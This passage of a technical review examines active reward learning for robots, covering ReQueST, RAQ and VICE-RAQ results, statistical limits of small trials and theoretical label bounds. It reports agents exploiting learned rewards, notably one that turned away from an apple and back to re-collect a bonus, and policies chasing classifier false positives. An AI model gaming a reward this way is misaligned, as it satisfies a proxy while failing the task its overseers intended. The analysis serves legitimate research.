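Rahtz and colleagues also trained agents with the original ReQueST labels. A moment counted as good if the agent ate an apple, unsafe if it was near the edge or a block, and neutral otherwise. These agents barely managed to eat one apple consistently.

Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the reward model had few examples of success to learn from. Reward sketches don't have this problem, because any clip in which the agent approaches an apple contains useful scores. The researchers suspect that the second round was affected too. If the predicted reward is flat almost everywhere, small changes to the actions don't raise it, so they can't guide the search for high-reward clips. The researchers' reward models were too poor to check this.

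Asking a person only whether a state is a success would lead to the same shortage if the answers were the only source of successes. RAQ and VICE-RAQ avoid this by starting with goal examples, and a method that used "yes" or "no" answers about hypothetical states would probably need to do the same.

### Errors that labelling did not remove

The quality of the environment model limits what a person can label. In the 3D arena, apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. Contractors were told to score a clip zero if it was too blurry to follow, and to treat an apple as absent if they weren't sure it was there. Some of these scores will have been wrong for the real scene. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of the reward model's mistakes came from these visual defects.

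The agent also exploited a part of the reward that no query covered. A sketch based on the distance to an apple gives an agent no reason to eat the apple, since it earns the most by standing beside it. The researchers therefore programmed a bonus of 100 for when the predicted reward reached at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes approached an apple, turned sharply away until it was out of view, then turned back to collect the bonus again. The program had optimised the second-round clips for the reward model's output without the bonus, so its search did not target this behaviour. Queries can expose exploitation in advance only if the search uses the same reward as the deployed robot.

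The researchers also couldn't simulate the whole deployment inside the environment model, because it didn't stay coherent for a full attempt. They instead chose the reward model's settings by how well agents performed in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this wouldn't be possible in a real-world application, where the aim is to find the mistakes before the robot acts.

### Letting a person choose the hypothetical states

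Another practical problem is that the clips can be slow to generate. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) repeated the Car Racing experiment with a person giving the labels. Each 50-step clip took more than three minutes to generate. The reward model they judged best needed 75 clips, so the person would have had to wait about four hours, on top of about 1 hour 40 minutes of labelling.

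In one comparison, a person replaced the four selection rules and drove the car inside the environment model, deliberately going off the road at times. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each supplied all the clips. With the same kind of labels, the resulting agent earned more reward than ReQueST's, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.06). The two agents drove on the grass about equally often.

A person is good at thinking of varied situations but doesn't know which of them the reward model gets wrong, so the person's driving doesn't replace queries about highly rated states. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest starting with the person's driving, then using one or a few rounds of optimised clips to cover what the person missed. That would cut most of the waiting. They haven't tried the combination, and they list a physical robot as a next step.

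Unrealistic clips were still a problem in 2026. In a later part of the study, two people each compared 600 pairs of clips, and both skipped the same 172 because the model had generated something impossible or the case was unclear.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, raise a different objection to ReQueST, that a person has to label every state in a clip. They instead ask the person only which of two generated clips is better. Generating the clips takes almost no extra computation, because the robot already simulates many possible trajectories whenever it plans its next action.

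*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a risk of asking which clip is better. A faulty environment model might let a robot pass through a wall and reach the exit of a maze in three steps instead of seven. A person who judges only the result may prefer the impossible route, and that answer rewards the model's error. A question about a single state is safer in this respect, because the last picture does show the robot at the exit and "yes" is the right answer. But a robot that plans with the same faulty model may still try to go through the wall.

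Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead ask which clip looks more realistic and use the answers to repair the environment model. They tested this in simulated mazes of 10 by 10 cells, with a program giving the answers in place of a person. After 1,600 answers about the parts where the model was most uncertain, the share of steps it predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of answers about randomly chosen parts raised it to 93.2%.

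### Asking about possible successes

ReQueST's rules are mostly good at finding failures. A generated state can also show a new kind of success, which the rule of picking the highest-rated states tends to miss. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) uses generated states this way to teach a program how to arrange objects after a single demonstration.

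Suppose the demonstration ends with a triangle next to a circle and a square nearby. This doesn't show whether the square's position matters. The program might hypothesize that only the distance between the triangle and the circle counts, then generate a scene that fits the hypothesis but looks different, with the square far away and the triangle on the other side of the circle. It then asks the person whether this arrangement is acceptable. A "yes" supports dropping the square from the goal, which lets the program accept a range of scenes that one demonstration could not show.

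In simulated tasks, with both simulated and human users, the method needed fewer queries than the alternatives and performed better on new arrangements. But it uses the objects' positions and assumes a planner that can reach any physically possible arrangement. A robot with only a camera has neither, so it would have to recognise the objects in its images before it could ask such precise questions.

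## How well did it work on real robots?

A real robot arm learned all three of the Berkeley group's tasks with VICE-RAQ and none of them with a frozen success classifier. The group also compared the methods in simulation, where repeating a training run takes only computer time. Those tests help us judge how much of the robot result could be luck.

### Three simulated tasks

The simulated robot was a copy of the Sawyer, a seven-jointed arm. Its policy received a 48-by-48-pixel colour image and nothing else, not even the arm's own joint angles. Singh describes the tasks in his thesis:

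- **Pushing.** The robot pushes a mug onto a coaster from a random starting position.
- **Door opening.** The robot opens a cabinet door by 45 degrees. The door starts closed half the time and up to 15 degrees open otherwise.
- **Picking.** The robot picks up a tennis ball from a random position and holds it at a particular spot 20 centimetres above the table.

The researchers supplied 10 goal examples per task and compared five rewards. Four came from classifiers: RAQ, VICE, VICE-RAQ and a frozen classifier. The fifth was a sparse reward that the simulator computed from the true state of the scene. They trained each combination of task and reward five times with different random seeds, so each run started from different network weights and random movements. Singh presents the results as learning curves with a short description, and the table summarises them.

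| Reward | Pushing | Door opening | Picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ | Solved in all runs | Nearly 100% success in all runs | Best by a wide margin |
| VICE | Solved in all runs | Solved in some runs | Slightly better than RAQ |
| RAQ | Solved in some runs | Solved in some runs | Slightly worse than VICE |
| Frozen classifier | Solved in some runs | Failed in all runs but one | Failed in most runs |
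| True sparse reward | Solved in some runs | Failed in all runs but one | Failed in most runs |

The simulated results in the pushing column are a poor basis for ranking VICE against RAQ, because Singh's paper is inconsistent about which of them kept up with VICE-RAQ on this task. The text says it was VICE, but the caption under the learning curves says it was RAQ.

Surprisingly, the true sparse reward (bottom row) did about as badly as the frozen classifier on every task, even though it has no false positives. In the door task, this reward doesn't change until the robot happens to move the door at least 30 degrees. As in the earlier test by Fu and colleagues, a reward that was always correct did not make up for the lack of graded scores.

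Adding queries to VICE made no visible difference in pushing, helped somewhat in door opening and helped a lot in picking. The harder tasks gained more, but they also had more frequent queries, with one every 25,000 steps in pushing, every 10,000 in door opening and every 1,000 in picking. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether difficulty or query frequency explains the larger gains.

### Three tasks on a real arm

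The real robot was also a Sawyer arm, with a camera that supplied 84-by-84-pixel colour images. Again, the policy did not receive joint angles or gripper positions. The person supplied 80 goal examples per task, eight times as many as in simulation.

| Task | What counts as success | What varies at the start | Robot steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | Mug completely within the coaster | Position of the mug | 6,200 | About 90 minutes |
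| Draping | Cloth over the box, not crumpled or wrinkled | No variation described | 25,000 | About 4 hours |
| Bookshelf | Book in any empty slot | Position of the arm holding the book | 19,000 | About 3 hours |

Singh writes in his blog post that the pushing task took slightly over an hour. The robot took about 105 steps a minute in the other two tasks. At that rate, 6,200 steps would take 59 minutes, so Singh's figure may include pauses.

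These are short runs for a robot learning from images. The learning curves for simulated pushing extend to 500,000 steps, about 80 times as many as the real arm took. Singh hypothesizes that the smoothed classifiers made learning faster, but the robot experiments don't test this because they didn't include an unsmoothed classifier. The real runs also had more goal examples and much more frequent queries than the simulated ones.

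After training, the researchers ran each final policy 10 times and counted the successes:

| Task | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Bookshelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

### What queries and visited-state negatives each added

The four methods cover every combination of two ingredients, queries and visited-state negatives. RAQ has only the queries, VICE has only the negatives, VICE-RAQ has both, and the frozen classifier has neither. The table can therefore be read as an ablation, with these differences in percentage points:

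| Change | Pushing | Draping | Bookshelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add queries to a frozen classifier | +60 | +100 | 0 |
| Add queries to VICE | +100 | 0 | +40 |
| Add visited-state negatives to a frozen classifier | 0 | +100 | +60 |
| Add visited-state negatives to RAQ | +40 | 0 | +100 |

The two ingredients, RAQ and VICE, each succeeded in 16 of 30 trials overall, though RAQ did better at pushing and VICE did better on the bookshelf task.

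"Add queries" also means different things in the first two rows, because RAQ learns mostly from "no" answers and VICE-RAQ only from "yes" answers. The explanations below for the three tasks are guesses, since no published experiment tests them.

**Draping.** Either ingredient was enough here, and VICE already succeeded every time, so queries could not improve its success rate. The arm starts with the cloth above the box, and a well-draped cloth probably looks much the same each time. If so, 80 pictures would cover nearly every success the robot could produce, and a person would have few new kinds of success to confirm. The frozen classifier still failed, so it must have made errors, but apparently a few dozen answers could correct them.

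Queries seem to have made the most difference to VICE on the pushing task, which is also the hardest result to explain. If the person had answered "no" to all 25 queries, VICE-RAQ would have been the same algorithm as VICE. So unless the two runs differed by luck, the robot must have got the mug onto the coaster at least once during training, and the program must have picked that image for a query. Singh's account of the results gives the number of queries but not the number of "yes" answers, which would have helped show whether this happened.

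VICE's classifier may have learned to recognise the 80 photographs by something other than the mug, such as the light or the position of the arm. The robot's own successes would then have scored low because they lacked that feature. A "yes" adds one of the robot's own images, with its usual lighting and arm position, to the goal examples, so the shortcut works less well. In a simulator, the same program renders the goal examples and the robot's images, which leaves fewer shortcuts of this kind. That would fit with VICE solving simulated pushing in all five runs from only 10 goal examples.

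VICE doesn't always need queries on real hardware. In *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained a nine-jointed robot hand to turn a valve by 180 degrees from 32-by-32-pixel images. With 20 goal pictures and no queries, VICE did about as well as training on a hand-designed reward based on the valve's true angle. The group overlaps with the one behind VICE-RAQ, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain why VICE worked here but failed at pushing. Either something about pushing made it fail, or it had one bad run.

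On the bookshelf task, RAQ failed completely, although the program asked more questions than in the other tasks. A book can narrowly miss a slot in many ways, such as stopping in front of the gap, resting against the edge of a neighbouring book, or tilting halfway in. If the classifier rated each of these as a success, RAQ would have had only a few dozen answers to correct them, while VICE could use all 19,000 visited states as negatives. The extra 40 points from adding queries to VICE could come from "yes" answers about slots or angles that the goal examples covered poorly.

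### How much can ten trials show?

Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. If a policy succeeds in all ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends down to about 0.69, because a policy with that rate would succeed ten times in a row 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025). The Wilson interval, an approximation many researchers prefer for small samples, is slightly narrower.

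| Result | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |

Samples this small are still common in robotics. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), for example, tests each method 12 times per task. It prints the Wilson intervals next to the success counts, whereas the table for VICE-RAQ has only the percentages.

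Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if two policies were equally good. That probability is about 0.00001 for 10 of 10 against 0 of 10, 0.01 for 6 of 10 against 0 of 10, and 0.09 for 10 of 10 against 6 of 10. So the 40-point gains in the ablation, from queries on the bookshelf and from visited-state negatives in pushing, could easily be chance. The 100-point gains could not, though the test only addresses whether these particular policies differed.

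The trials may also provide less evidence than you would expect from their number. If the draping task started the same way each time, one policy's ten attempts would be nearly the same attempt repeated ten times.

### How many training runs?

A bigger problem is that the confidence intervals apply to individual trained policies, not to the methods that produced them. A method can produce a good policy in one training run and a useless one in the next, and ten trials of a single policy can't show this. In simulation, RAQ and VICE each succeeded on the door task with some seeds and failed with others.

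Each percentage in the robot table probably rests on one training run. Singh describes the figures as averages across 10 trials and doesn't mention repeated training. He also refers to "the policy", singular, learned with VICE-RAQ on the bookshelf, and gives the ability to repeat runs as a reason for including simulated experiments. The instructions for the code released with *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* cover only the simulated tasks. Their sentence "All results in the paper were averaged across five random seeds" explains a setting for those tasks, so it probably doesn't apply to the robot results.

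Single runs are understandable because robot experiments take so long. Running every task once with one method takes about 8.5 hours, so all four methods take 34 hours if they train for equally long. Five runs of each would take 170 hours, with a person nearby to answer queries and deal with problems. Daniel and colleagues did run their grasping and pendulum experiments three times each, but those were much smaller.

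With one run per cell, a 0% is hard to interpret. If VICE produced a working pushing policy in four runs out of five, the table would still show 0% one time in five, and nobody could tell from the ten trials that the run was unlucky. If a whole training run counts as one observation, VICE-RAQ succeeded in 3 of 3 and the frozen classifier in 0 of 3. Even that difference, the largest in the table, has a p-value of 0.1 under Fisher's test, and the exact confidence interval for 3 of 3 extends down to 29%.

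The simulated results make the overall ranking more believable. Across all six tasks, simulated and real, VICE-RAQ was at or near the top and the frozen classifier was at or near the bottom, which is unlikely to be luck. The differences between tasks have much less support. RAQ beat VICE by 60 points in real pushing, but Singh writes that VICE succeeded more reliably than RAQ in simulated pushing. Queries seem to matter more for a mug than for a cloth, but that difference could be noise.

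### Comparisons the experiment left out

All the robot runs with queries used the highest-rated rule and a fixed schedule, with one query every 250 steps for pushing and the bookshelf and one every 500 for draping. No run chose queries at random or by the ambiguity rule, and none varied the number of queries. The table supports asking a person about some states, but it can't show that the highest-rated states were the right ones to ask about. The case for choosing those states still rests on reasoning and the unpublished comparison with entropy.

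The queries in VICE-RAQ are effectively a way to collect more goal examples during training, so they should also have been compared with VICE given the same number of extra photographs beforehand. If 105 photographs had worked as well for pushing as 80 photographs and 25 queries, there would be little reason to keep a person beside the robot. I expect the queries would do better, because they show successes as the robot actually produces them, but nobody has tested this.

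### Later robot studies

No other group seems to have published a replication of VICE-RAQ on a real robot. Singh's thesis, two years after the original paper, reprints its table of robot results without new runs. But several later systems use a person's answers to update a success classifier on real robots, and one is fairly close to the original design.

In *AVID*, Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019) taught a Sawyer arm to operate a coffee machine and to take a cup out of a closed drawer. A neural network translated videos of a person doing each task into pictures of the robot, and the researchers picked out the frames that showed each stage completed. They trained a separate success classifier for each stage, using that stage's frames as goal examples and all other robot images as negatives. The robot planned its movements using the classifier's log probability as the reward.

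Whenever the classifier rated the last image of an attempt above 0.8, the program asked the person whether the stage was done. If the person said yes, the image was added to the goal examples and the robot moved on to the next stage. If the person said no, the image became a negative example, and the robot moved about randomly from where it was while the program asked several more questions. These questions gave the classifier more labels in the region where it had just been wrong. RAQ doesn't do this because it makes only one query per interval.

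The robot succeeded in 8 of 10 coffee-making trials after 131 key presses from the person, and in 7 of 10 cup-retrieval trials after 126. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 97% for coffee and 35% to 93% for the cup. For coffee, success meant moving the gripper to within five centimetres above the button, where a programmed movement would then press it.

These results show that a person can supply this kind of answer throughout a longer task, but they give little evidence of how much the answers helped. Smith and colleagues compared their system with versions that used whole videos or planned in pixels, and with methods that imitate demonstrations. They didn't test a version without queries, which would have been awkward because the robot also used the answers to decide when to move on and when to go back. The version that planned in pixels also used human feedback but never completed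 either task, so answers alone were not enough.

Hartikainen and colleagues also used queries for the valve task, but without a success classifier. Every 10,000 steps, a person looked at the final images of several recent attempts and picked the one closest to the goal. The reward was the negative of the predicted number of steps to the chosen image. With 10 choices in the first half of an eight-hour run, and no goal photographs, the hand did about as well as with VICE or the true reward. This result supports asking people about states the robot has reached, though here the person chose among images instead of answering a yes-or-no question.

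At a much larger scale, *MT-Opt* (2021) trained one policy for 12 tasks, such as lifting a plastic carrot or placing food on a plate, and tested it on seven robots. Users first supplied pictures of successes and near misses. As the robots learned, people labelled more images from situations where the success detector was inaccurate, including new states the robots had discovered, and the team retrained the detector on them. People labelled about 5,000 images per task. The final policy lifted an arbitrary object 89% of the time, but the experiments varied how the tasks shared data, not whether people kept correcting the detector, so they don't isolate the effect of the corrections. Still, an experienced team with plenty of robots found that a detector trained in advance was not enough.

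The most direct hardware evidence for updating a classifier on a person's answers comes from *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which trained two kinds of robot arm on six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and wiping a table, and changed the lighting partway through. The operator confirms each successful attempt. Confirmed frames become positive examples and all other frames weak negatives, much as in VICE-RAQ. After the lighting changed, the updated classifier's outputs came to match the operator's judgments again, while a frozen classifier's still matched them poorly.

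Here the operator decides when to respond, so there is no selection rule to evaluate. The researchers also measured agreement with the confirmations rather than with actual success. They note that a missing confirmation doesn't prove failure, since the operator may have responded late or forgotten to respond.

Other robot projects used VICE without the queries. *REBOOT* (2023), which teaches a robot hand to manipulate objects, trains a VICE classifier on goal pictures from a person. *Self-Improving Robots* takes its goal examples from the last few frames of each demonstration, so one demonstration supplies several. If a project already has demonstrations, getting more positives this way is easier than interrupting a person every few minutes. This may be part of why nobody has repeated the original experiment.

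## How many labels does it take?

For each task on the real arm, a person supplied 80 goal examples before training and answered 25 to 75 queries during it. That makes 105 labels for pushing, 130 for draping and 155 for the bookshelf. The table shows how the queries were spread over each run. The answering times assume 3.7 seconds per answer, the average that Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues (2025) measured in *ASKDAGGER* for a person approving a robot's plan on a screen.

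| Task | Queries | Steps between queries | Share of states labelled | Minutes between queries | Total answering time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 25 | 250 | 0.40% | 3.6 | 1.5 minutes |
| Draping | 50 | 500 | 0.20% | 4.8 | 3.1 minutes |
| Bookshelf | 75 | 250 | 0.39% | 2.4 | 4.6 minutes |

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* describes RAQ as "barely using 0.1% of the data collected", but the runs on the real arm used two to four times that share. The figure fits simulated picking, which used one query every 1,000 steps. In simulated pushing the share was only 0.004%, or one query every 25,000 steps. A simulated pushing run of 500,000 steps would still use 20 queries, close to the 25 on the real arm, so the share depends more on how long the robot practises than on how much the person labels.

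The counts don't show how many queries the robot needed. The Berkeley group chose the interval between queries based on the expected length of the run and a query budget, and found this "sufficient". But ten queries might have been enough for the pushing task.

### What the count leaves out

Answering the questions took a few minutes at most, but someone had to be available for 90 minutes to four hours to answer one every few minutes. They could do other work nearby but couldn't leave for long. At about 105 steps a minute, an answer that comes ten minutes late leaves a false positive uncorrected for about 1,000 more steps.

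The goal examples probably took longer to collect than the answers. If it takes ten seconds to arrange the scene and take a picture, 80 pictures take about 13 minutes.

Resetting the scene could take longer than answering the queries. Luijkx and colleagues' setup needed an eight-second reset after every four actions. If a person had to put the mug back after every 50 steps, at eight seconds each time, a pushing run of 6,200 steps would need 124 resets. These would take about 17 minutes, roughly eleven times as long as the queries.

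A robot trained with VICE alone also needs resets, so the queries don't add that work. If a person is already there to reset the scene, answering 25 questions takes very little extra effort. But if the robot can reset the scene itself, someone may have to stay just to answer the queries.

### Comparisons with other methods

The Berkeley group compared these numbers with the goal examples that the original VICE needed. Their paper puts that number at several thousand in one place and about 50,000 for images in another. Eighty pictures and a few dozen answers are far fewer than either figure, but not all of the reduction comes from the queries. The group's off-policy VICE, without queries, solved simulated pushing from 10 goal examples and real draping from 80. In a simulator, a program can also generate thousands of success states without a person.

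The paper also compares VICE-RAQ with a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, in which people watch two clips of behaviour and pick the better one. In simulation and without images, that method used about a thousand answers over tens of millions of steps, or at most one per 10,000 steps. VICE-RAQ needed far fewer answers in total, but people labelled at least 20 times as large a share of its steps.

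Comparing two clips takes longer than answering yes or no about one picture, but a person can do it before the robot has succeeded at anything. Early in training, the answer to a success query will almost always be "no". If the chance of a "yes" is 5%, the answer carries 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. Other methods require more per label. For example, Rahtz and colleagues' contractors drew curves over whole clips, after 160 hours of exploring.

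Percentages are also hard to compare. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SURE needed labels for 3.17% of the states in a small two-room world and 0.20% of those in a medium-sized maze, but that meant roughly 480 labels for the two-room world and 4,000 for the maze.

### When to ask

A fixed interval is simple, but it spaces the queries evenly even though their value changes during a run. The earliest queries mostly go to plain failures, and the latest to successes that the classifier already recognises. In between, the policy may find a false positive just after a query and exploit it until the next one, a delay of at most 500 steps on the real arm but up to 25,000 in simulated pushing. The user also has to guess the run's length in advance to stay within the budget.

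The robot can instead ask for a label only when the classifier's score passes a threshold. Smith and colleagues' coffee-making robot used a threshold of 0.8, which avoids pointless early questions. But once most attempts score above 0.8, the robot asks after nearly every one.

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) use the robot's progress to decide when to ask for help. Their program asks if performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, then waits a while before it can ask again. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with another program supplying the correct action on request. The arm succeeded every time with 0.66 queries per success, half of the 1.33 it used when it could ask at every step. But randomly timed queries did just as well, with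 0.63, so the saving came from asking less often, and the timing made no visible difference. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the easy task, in which the robot knew the cube's position and its reward already reflected the distance to it.

Progress would be a risky signal for timing RAQ's label requests, because the program can measure it only by the classifier's own scores. Those scores rise while the policy exploits the classifier, so the robot appears to be improving. The program would request a label only after the scores had levelled off, when the policy had already learned to reach the false positive.

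### A threshold that adjusts itself

In ASkDAgger, the method of Luijkx and colleagues, a robot learns from demonstrations to carry out commands such as putting cyan blocks in a yellow bowl. For each command, it plans where to pick and place, and estimates how uncertain the plan is. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the robot shows the plan to a person before acting. The person accepts the plan or demonstrates the right action, and can also mark a wrong plan as correct for some other command. ASkDAgger adjusts the threshold to catch a chosen share of the robot's mistakes.

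The user chooses the sensitivity, which is the share of wrong plans that the robot should show to the person. This is hard to control because the program never finds out whether the plans it didn't show were wrong. It therefore estimates the missing answers:

1. Take the most recent plans, going back far enough to include at least 15 that the person rejected.
2. Fit a straight line to the trend in uncertainty, and use it to bring older values in line with the robot's current level of confidence.
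3. Fit a curve that gives the probability of rejection at each level of uncertainty.
4. For every plan the person didn't see, draw "accepted" or "rejected" at random with the probability from the curve.
5. Place the threshold so that the required share of rejected plans lies above it. Repeat the random draws several times and use the median threshold.

The robot also shows 20% of its plans regardless of uncertainty, so the program gets some answers about plans it was confident in. If the threshold alone catches a share g of the wrong plans, the total share caught is g + 0.2(1 − g). To catch 90%, g must be 0.875. With 16 rejected plans in the window, the threshold goes just below the uncertainty of the 14th most uncertain one.

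The method needs step 4, which estimates the missing answers. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the full method reached a sensitivity of 0.899 for a target of 0.9. Without step 4 it reached only 0.628, because nearly all the known mistakes were ones the model had been uncertain about, and the program set the threshold too high.

On four simulated tabletop tasks, ASkDAgger did as well as or better than three other methods that ask for help, and needed fewer demonstrations. One of the three used the same threshold method, so ASkDAgger's advantage over that method must come from how it reuses accepted and relabelled plans. Luijkx and colleagues didn't compare their threshold with a fixed interval, so the threshold's effect on the number of questions is unknown.

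The savings in time are smaller than the savings in demonstrations. When a real robot inserted bolts into an engine block, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds and demonstrating one took 7.0. But the robot also needed about 33 seconds per action for planning, moving and resets, so the totals were about 37 and 40 seconds. If every kind of answer counts equally, ASkDAgger needed the most answers of the four methods during training, though it still did better with objects missing from the training commands.

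The method would have to be modified for a success classifier. A threshold on uncertainty would miss confident false positives, as the ambiguity rule does, so the program could put the threshold on the score instead and aim to catch a chosen share of the false positives. Collecting 15 known mistakes would then use more than half the queries in a 25-query run. In RAQ, these "no" answers would still train the classifier, but the threshold would become reliable only late in the run. Asking a person about a random 20% of steps is also impossible when the robot takes more than one step a second.

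### What theory says about the number of labels

Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved a limit on the number of yes-or-no answers a robot needs. Their robot first explores without any reward. The program then picks stored pairs of a state and an action, and a person judges each one good or bad. Each pick is the pair on which the plausible models of the person's answers disagree most, given the pairs already picked. The picks don't depend on the answers, so the person can get all the questions in one batch. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of queries is at most

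H × dim² / Δ²

H is the number of steps in an attempt, and dim measures how complicated the person's judgments can be. For a linear model, dim is roughly the number of features. Δ is how far the person's accuracy is above 50%, so someone who is right at least 80% of the time has a Δ of 0.3. If accuracy falls to 60%, Δ is 0.1 and the limit is nine times as high.

The proof shows that after N picks, the largest remaining disagreement is at most about dim/√N. Once it falls below Δ, the program can distinguish good from bad for every stored pair. Setting dim/√N equal to Δ gives N = dim²/Δ². The factor H appears because Kong and Yang learn a separate reward for each step of an attempt.

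The limit doesn't depend on how good the final policy has to be. A standard algorithm needs a reward for every step, and about four times as many rewards to halve the policy's shortfall. In Kong and Yang's method, all the stored labels are right, so a better policy takes more exploration but no more answers.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The program's family of models includes one that describes the person's answers exactly.
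- The person is more likely right than wrong about every state, by at least Δ. A mug on the very edge of the coaster could break this assumption.
- Errors are random and independent of each other.
- The environment has few enough states to list, or follows a linear model with known features, so that the robot can explore all of it.

The formula is more useful for showing which factors matter than for predicting the number of queries. With H = 50, dim = 10 and Δ = 0.3, it gives about 56,000. A success classifier that scores every step by the same rule shouldn't need the factor H, but the estimate would still be about 1,100. Kong and Yang's small simulation needed far fewer. Reaching a policy within 0.02 of the best took about 70 queries, compared with about 200 without active selection. Getting within 0.01 took about 150, so below the theoretical limit, the number of queries did depend on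 the accuracy required.

Later work seems not to have lowered this limit for yes-or-no answers about single states, but it has weakened some of the assumptions. Zhang and colleagues' bound for SURE allows rewards of any size, not just good or bad, but the number of labels again depends on the accuracy required. In the simplest case, halving the part of the bound that depends on labels takes about four times as many labels. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies comparisons between attempts and describes finding a practical way to choose queries as still an open challenge for the field.

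More labels can't correct every kind of error. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that, for comparisons, the total reward lost over K attempts is at least about

max(√(dim × H × K / M), ω)

M is the number of labels per attempt, and ω is the total amount by which the labellers' answers may depart from the true preferences. Suppose dim = 10, H = 50, K = 1,000 and ω = 200. Raising M from 1 to 12 then lowers the limit from about 707 to about 204. With 13 or more labels per attempt, the limit stays at 200.

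### Why the theory doesn't cover a neural classifier on images

Part of Kong and Yang's dim is the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which no answer can be worked out from the earlier ones. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) calculates it for a single ReLU unit, the building block of most image networks. With d input numbers, it is at least

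(R/4ε)^(d/2)

where R sets the scale of the unit's output and ε is the error allowed in an answer. If R/4ε is 10, a unit with 10 inputs already has an eluder dimension of at least 100,000. The real robot's images had 84 × 84 pixels in three colours, or 21,168 numbers, which gives 10 to the power of 10,584. Kong and Yang's definition lets ε shrink to zero, so for such a unit their limit is infinite.

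The number is so large because a ReLU unit can output zero almost everywhere and a positive value in one small region. There is room for an enormous number of such regions. Any of them could contain a false positive, and labeling a state in one gives no information about the others.

Some bounds do cover neural networks, but only for ordinary classification. *Active Learning with Neural Networks* (Zhu and Nowak, 2022) assumes that the probability of a "yes" changes smoothly with the input and that few inputs are close to 50–50. With typical values for both assumptions, and leaving out some smaller factors, the number of labels grows as (1/ε)^(d/2 + 1), where ε is now the classifier's extra error. For ε = 0.1, that is 100 labels with two inputs and a million with ten. With 21,168 inputs, it is again far more than anyone could collect. Other researchers had already proved that no method can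 do much better in the worst case.

If the classifier may decline to judge difficult inputs, the number of labels grows much more slowly, as a power of log(1/ε). *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) shows that for some simpler models, the number can stop growing as the permitted error shrinks. But a robot needs a reward at every step, so if the classifier declined to judge a state, the program would have to make up a reward or ask the person.

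The experiments needed far fewer labels than these worst cases. Pictures of one table from a fixed camera differ mainly in the positions of the arm and a few objects, so they vary in far fewer than 21,168 ways. A useful bound would have to account for this and for how a trained network generalises from one picture to similar ones.

Even then, the bound would have to allow for a changing set of images. In RAQ, each answer changes the reward, the policy then moves to new states, and a guarantee for the old images doesn't extend to the new ones. Zhu and Nowak assume that the inputs always come from the same distribution. Kong and Yang have the robot explore everything before the person answers anything, which takes much more experience as the environment gets larger. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) cites earlier methods that need experience proportional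 to the square of the number of states, which is impractical if every camera image is a separate state.

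## What can still go wrong when a person answers the queries?

Even if a person answers every query correctly, the robot can still spend much of its training on false positives. Each answer corrects the classifier only on one state and others that look like it, so the policy may shift to different states that the classifier wrongly rates highly.

### How long exploitation can last

A simple model of RAQ gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose the classifier starts with K separate regions of false positives, each easier to reach than a real success. The policy goes to one region, the next query shows a state from it, the person says "no", and retraining removes the region. The policy then takes d steps to find another. If T is the number of steps between queries and d is smaller than T,

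- removing every region takes K queries and K × T steps
- the robot earns false rewards for K × (T − d) of those steps

The pushing run on the real arm had a T of 250 and a budget of 25 queries. With 10 regions and a d of 100, the person would remove them all in 2,500 steps, and the robot would earn false rewards for 1,500 of those. With 40 regions, 15 would be left after the 25 queries. Asking twice as often halves the time to remove each region, but removing all K regions still takes K answers.

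The person needs to give far fewer answers if each correction generalises. Suppose each "no" also removes a share g of the other regions because they look similar. One "no" then reduces R regions to (1 − g)(R − 1). The table gives the approximate number of "no" answers needed to remove every region.

| Regions at the start | g = 0 | g = 10% | g = 25% | g = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
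| 40 | 40 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 24 | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, 25 answers are enough for about 116 regions instead of 25. This may partly explain why a few dozen answers were enough for some tasks, but the Berkeley group measured neither K nor g.

Generalising from an answer can also do harm. A "no" about a mug on the coaster's edge may lower the score of a mug properly on the coaster, and retraining can raise scores elsewhere. If each answer removes one region of wrongly high scores but creates a new one half the time, 40 regions take 80 answers, and if it creates a new one every time, the person never finishes.

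The model doesn't fit VICE-RAQ, where the robot's own visits lower the score of a false positive and a "no" adds nothing.

### Why a run of "yes" answers proves little

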